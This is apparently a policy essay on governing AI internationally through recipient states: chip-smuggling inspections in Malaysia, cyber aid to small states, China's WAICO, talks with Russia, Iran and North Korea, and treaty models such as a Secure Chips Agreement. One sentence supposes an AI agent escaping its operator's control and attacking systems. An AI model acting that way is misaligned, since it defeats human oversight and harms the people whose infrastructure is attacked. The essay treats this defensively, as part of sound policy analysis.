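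The government quickly changed its position on one suspect company. On 12 November, Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the company accused of running Nvidia chips for Alibaba, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he said that the relevant agencies were verifying the case, and referred a question about a police investigation to the home minister. By then the ministry was also preparing to warn operators about companies on American blacklists, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The American rule came out between Johari's two statements, which is weak evidence that it caused the change, but the timing fits a government that wants to keep its chip supply.

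Inspections would be practical. Of 117 approved data-centre projects, 55 are operating, so a team that visited one a week would see almost all of them in a year. If a smuggler had removed one in twenty of the servers a large centre declared, an inspector who looked for 60 of the declared servers, chosen at random by serial number, would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Johari has not said whether operators must report serial numbers or whether anyone will inspect. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that a lack of physical audits could undermine the law.

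Counting the servers in a data centre can reveal that chips have been smuggled out, but not that prohibited customers are renting the servers. Finding those customers requires access to contracts and usage records. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's consent, and Emirati officials are considering similar "digital embassies". If host states granted this status to foreign AI servers, they would give up the right to inspect them, which could put those records out of reach.

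Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil face the same American licence requirement as Malaysia. Dealing directly with these governments is only as effective as the weakest of them, because tenants and smugglers can move from one country to another. If it works, the benefit extends well beyond the region, because a loss of computing power in Johor or Bangkok also delays the next Chinese open-weight models.

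### Ordinary adopters

Most countries have no large data centres to inspect. A source state or a rich neighbour can ask them to secure their networks and prosecute people who misuse AI, and can offer money, training and early warning of security flaws. After the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, for example, the United States gave the country $25 million for cybersecurity.

This kind of agreement is unusually easy to check. Anyone can scan the internet for unpatched or exposed systems, and a government that cheats mainly harms itself. The help also works against attackers whatever model they use. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They also cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's NCSC that attacks by current models are noisy and fairly easy to detect, which helps defenders who monitor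 their systems. Small states can also pool their resources, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regional computing and expertise for governments that cannot afford their own.

Laws against misuse need less money but more policing. About 80 states have joined the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which requires its members to outlaw hacking and help each other's investigators. The UN General Assembly adopted a second cybercrime convention in December 2024, after a campaign that Russia began. Both apply whether or not the hacker used AI. Human-rights groups oppose the UN convention because governments could use its powers against journalists and dissidents, and any new law on AI misuse would carry the same danger.

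China makes its offer through the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based, and the UN Secretary-General attended. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Beijing had encouraged companies to release models openly, but that its planning ministry also tied sharing them to compliance systems. It adds that China's standards body had begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models. An organisation that distributes models could later attach conditions to them.

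In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the offer with China's sale of telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, without requiring it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining power. With AI, the free weights attract users to Chinese chips, cloud services and training. Huawei has promised training for 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa.

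A country that downloads a Chinese model can keep it forever and depends on China only for the next release, which limits what Beijing could demand. Southeast Asian developers have deliberately built on both American and Chinese models, and Sharma thinks that a ministry able to retrain on another model within a few months is not yet tied to one supplier. Competition between the two source states therefore weakens the conditions that either can set. An adopter that also needs American chips is in a weaker position. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI service that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

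The organisation could still lower the risk of terrorists and criminals getting malicious code if its members pledged to prosecute them. Such a pledge would fit a concern that China's commerce ministry has expressed. Getting members to limit what their own armies do would be much harder.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The United States has little to offer hostile states in a deal, since it is unlikely to include chips. It can threaten sanctions or retaliation, or look for limits that both sides want.

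Russia and the United States have tried direct dealings the most. In 2013 they set up direct lines for cyber incidents, including a telephone link between senior officials. The Obama administration used one of these lines in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, after Russian spies had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails.

A later attempt got further. In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack, and officials began talks about Russian ransomware gangs. The following January, Russia's FSB arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, one of the worst gangs, at American request, and a Russian court later jailed four of them. Weeks after the arrests Russia invaded Ukraine, and the talks stopped. Even a hostile government can act against criminals on its territory when that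 benefits it, but it stops cooperating when the benefit ends.

When these governments discuss AI itself, they usually discuss principles. Russia and Iran belong to BRICS, whose leaders issued a joint statement in July 2025 calling for the UN to have a central role in AI governance. The next month, the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, with its first meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. A 2024 treaty between Russia and North Korea instead lists AI as a field for cooperation.

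Russia has taken part in the formal Geneva talks on autonomous weapons since they began in 2017, but it opposes a binding treaty. In December 2024 it voted with Belarus and North Korea against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons that 166 states supported.

Governments also have narrower arrangements for handling incidents. More than 100 states have named officials to a UN directory of contacts for cyber emergencies, which was proposed by Russia and opened in 2024. Calling these contacts could help a government find out whether an attack came from spies, criminals or an AI agent that had escaped its operator's control. It would not help against an attack that the other government intended.

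Sanctions have a poor record here. If Iran was behind the French refrigeration attack, neither sanctions nor the airstrikes on Iran earlier in 2026 prevented it. Enforcement has also weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and 11 states had to form their own monitoring team.

The most plausible request is a limit on particular acts. All three states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing biological weapons by any means, so using an AI model to help is already illegal. The convention has no inspectors, and the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking it. Even so, these governments have some reason to stop private groups from getting such weapons, because they could be the victims.

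Limits on attacking civilian infrastructure are harder to apply to AI, because the same data centre can serve both banks and armies. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it had supported American military intelligence. Two Amazon sites in the UAE were also attacked in March 2026.

### Treaties modelled on earlier ones

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would let only states with certified rules import the best chips. Governments would start by numbering and registering every such chip. They would then record each change of owner and audit a random selection of chips, and later build checks into the chips themselves.

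The international agency that inspected the national rules would also share the benefits of the technology, as the IAEA does. Belfield suggests that auditors of large data centres could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditors would not learn what the chip was computing.

The scheme gives governments an incentive to join, since most want chips, and it could start among friendly states. Belfield expects it to take years or decades. A related plan for a joint American and allied AI project leaves agreements with adversaries until last. The scheme's main weakness for this purpose is that it focuses on the largest computing sites. It could reveal a Gulf state secretly training a frontier model, but not an intelligence service running a downloaded one on three servers.

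Resolution 1540 offers a cheaper model. The Security Council could require every state to criminalise AI-assisted attacks by private groups, make data centres identify their larger customers, and report on what it had done. A committee could match poor states with donors, as the 1540 Committee does. The rule would require no chip technology and would apply at once even to states that had signed no treaty.

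China and Russia could veto a UN Security Council resolution on AI, so it could cover only threats they also fear. Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, passed unanimously because it dealt with terrorists and smugglers and did not restrict governments' own weapons. A version for AI would also leave out governments' own systems, and its committee would still depend on what governments chose to report.

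### Leverage, checking and reward

Critics of engagement are largely right that Iran and North Korea, and Russia while its war lasts, are among the states most likely to do harm and have the least to gain from an agreement. But these states' operations also depend on places outside their control. Hackers rent servers abroad, fake news sites need hosting companies, and smuggled chips pass through foreign ports. In May 2024, police in several countries carried out Operation Endgame, taking down more than 100 servers that criminals used to install malware. The servers were in about ten countries, including Bulgaria, Lithuania and the Netherlands. Such cooperation does not stop Russia from running a model in Moscow, but it removes some of the servers its hackers use to reach their targets.

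Nobody can check what runs on a private server, and twenty H100s fit in a cupboard, so a promise not to possess a model is nearly worthless.

Outsiders can check a government's promise not to use AI in particular ways by looking at the results, because victims and security companies can often trace an attack. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach to chemical weapons, banning their use in war but not their possession. France took four weeks to blame a named Iranian unit for the refrigeration attack. Tracing has limits, since Iran denied responsibility and some attacks stay hidden for years. Propaganda or domestic surveillance may have no foreign victim to complain.

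It is somewhat easier to check how much computing a partner does than what it possesses. Thousands of chips need a large building and several megawatts of power, so inspectors at declared sites could see whether a partner was running far more than it had agreed to.

Talks can also reward bad conduct. A government that hosts smugglers or attackers may expect something in return for stopping them, and others may learn to create a problem so that they can bargain over ending it. Smuggling through Malaysia's ports put it in a position to ask for easier licences. One answer is to separate talks that only exchange warnings from bargains that transfer something valuable. A telephone line to Moscow, for example, gives Russia nothing it could use in an attack. If a deal includes chips, the supplier can deliver them in stages after inspections. The expiry date on G42's access works similarly, although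 the test is whether the company has become American, not how it has behaved.

Under the Gulf agreements, the United States gave the UAE chips partly in return for help in a war, so other governments may conclude that military loyalty or money matters more than careful control of AI. Washington's promises also look unreliable. It set limits on most countries' chips in January 2025, abandoned them that May, and cut off its allies' access to two models without warning in June 2026. A recipient has little reason to accept lasting inspections in exchange for supplies that may stop.

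### Where engagement can replace source controls

The value of dealing with recipients depends on the risk as well as the state. The last column gives a judgement about each risk as of late 2026.

| Risk | What source controls do | What a recipient government could add | Role of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals in a cooperative state misuse a published model | Very little after publication | Arrests, seizure of machines, better defences | Replaces source control |
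| A friendly state's forces misuse AI | Little, if the state already has chips and weights | Promises about particular uses, which are hard to check | Could replace it, but the chip agreements don't ask |
| Chips or computing power leak through a host state | Set the rules and the penalties | Customs checks, inspections, tenant records | Supports it |
| A hostile state trains models or runs them on a large scale | Limit its chips | Host states can block smuggling and rentals | Supports it, through third countries |
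| A hostile state uses a published model for espionage | Almost nothing | The hostile government will not help | Neither works |
| A hostile state has a secret weapons programme | Keep the newest hosted models out of easy reach | A treaty ban without inspectors | Neither works well |

The second row is the easiest to improve, because the United States is already negotiating and has chips to bargain with. It could ask Gulf governments to give up specific acts, such as hacking journalists' phones, in the agreements that supply their armed forces. A victim or a security researcher could expose a breach, as has happened with commercial spyware, and the government responsible would risk losing its next delivery of chips. But Washington has reasons not to ask, since it wants Gulf investment, military help and a customer that does not buy from China.

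For the rows where neither works, protection has to come from the countries that a hostile state would attack. They can repair their systems, screen DNA orders and warn each other about intrusions without the attacker's consent. These measures are also dealings between governments, and ordinary adopters need the most help with them.
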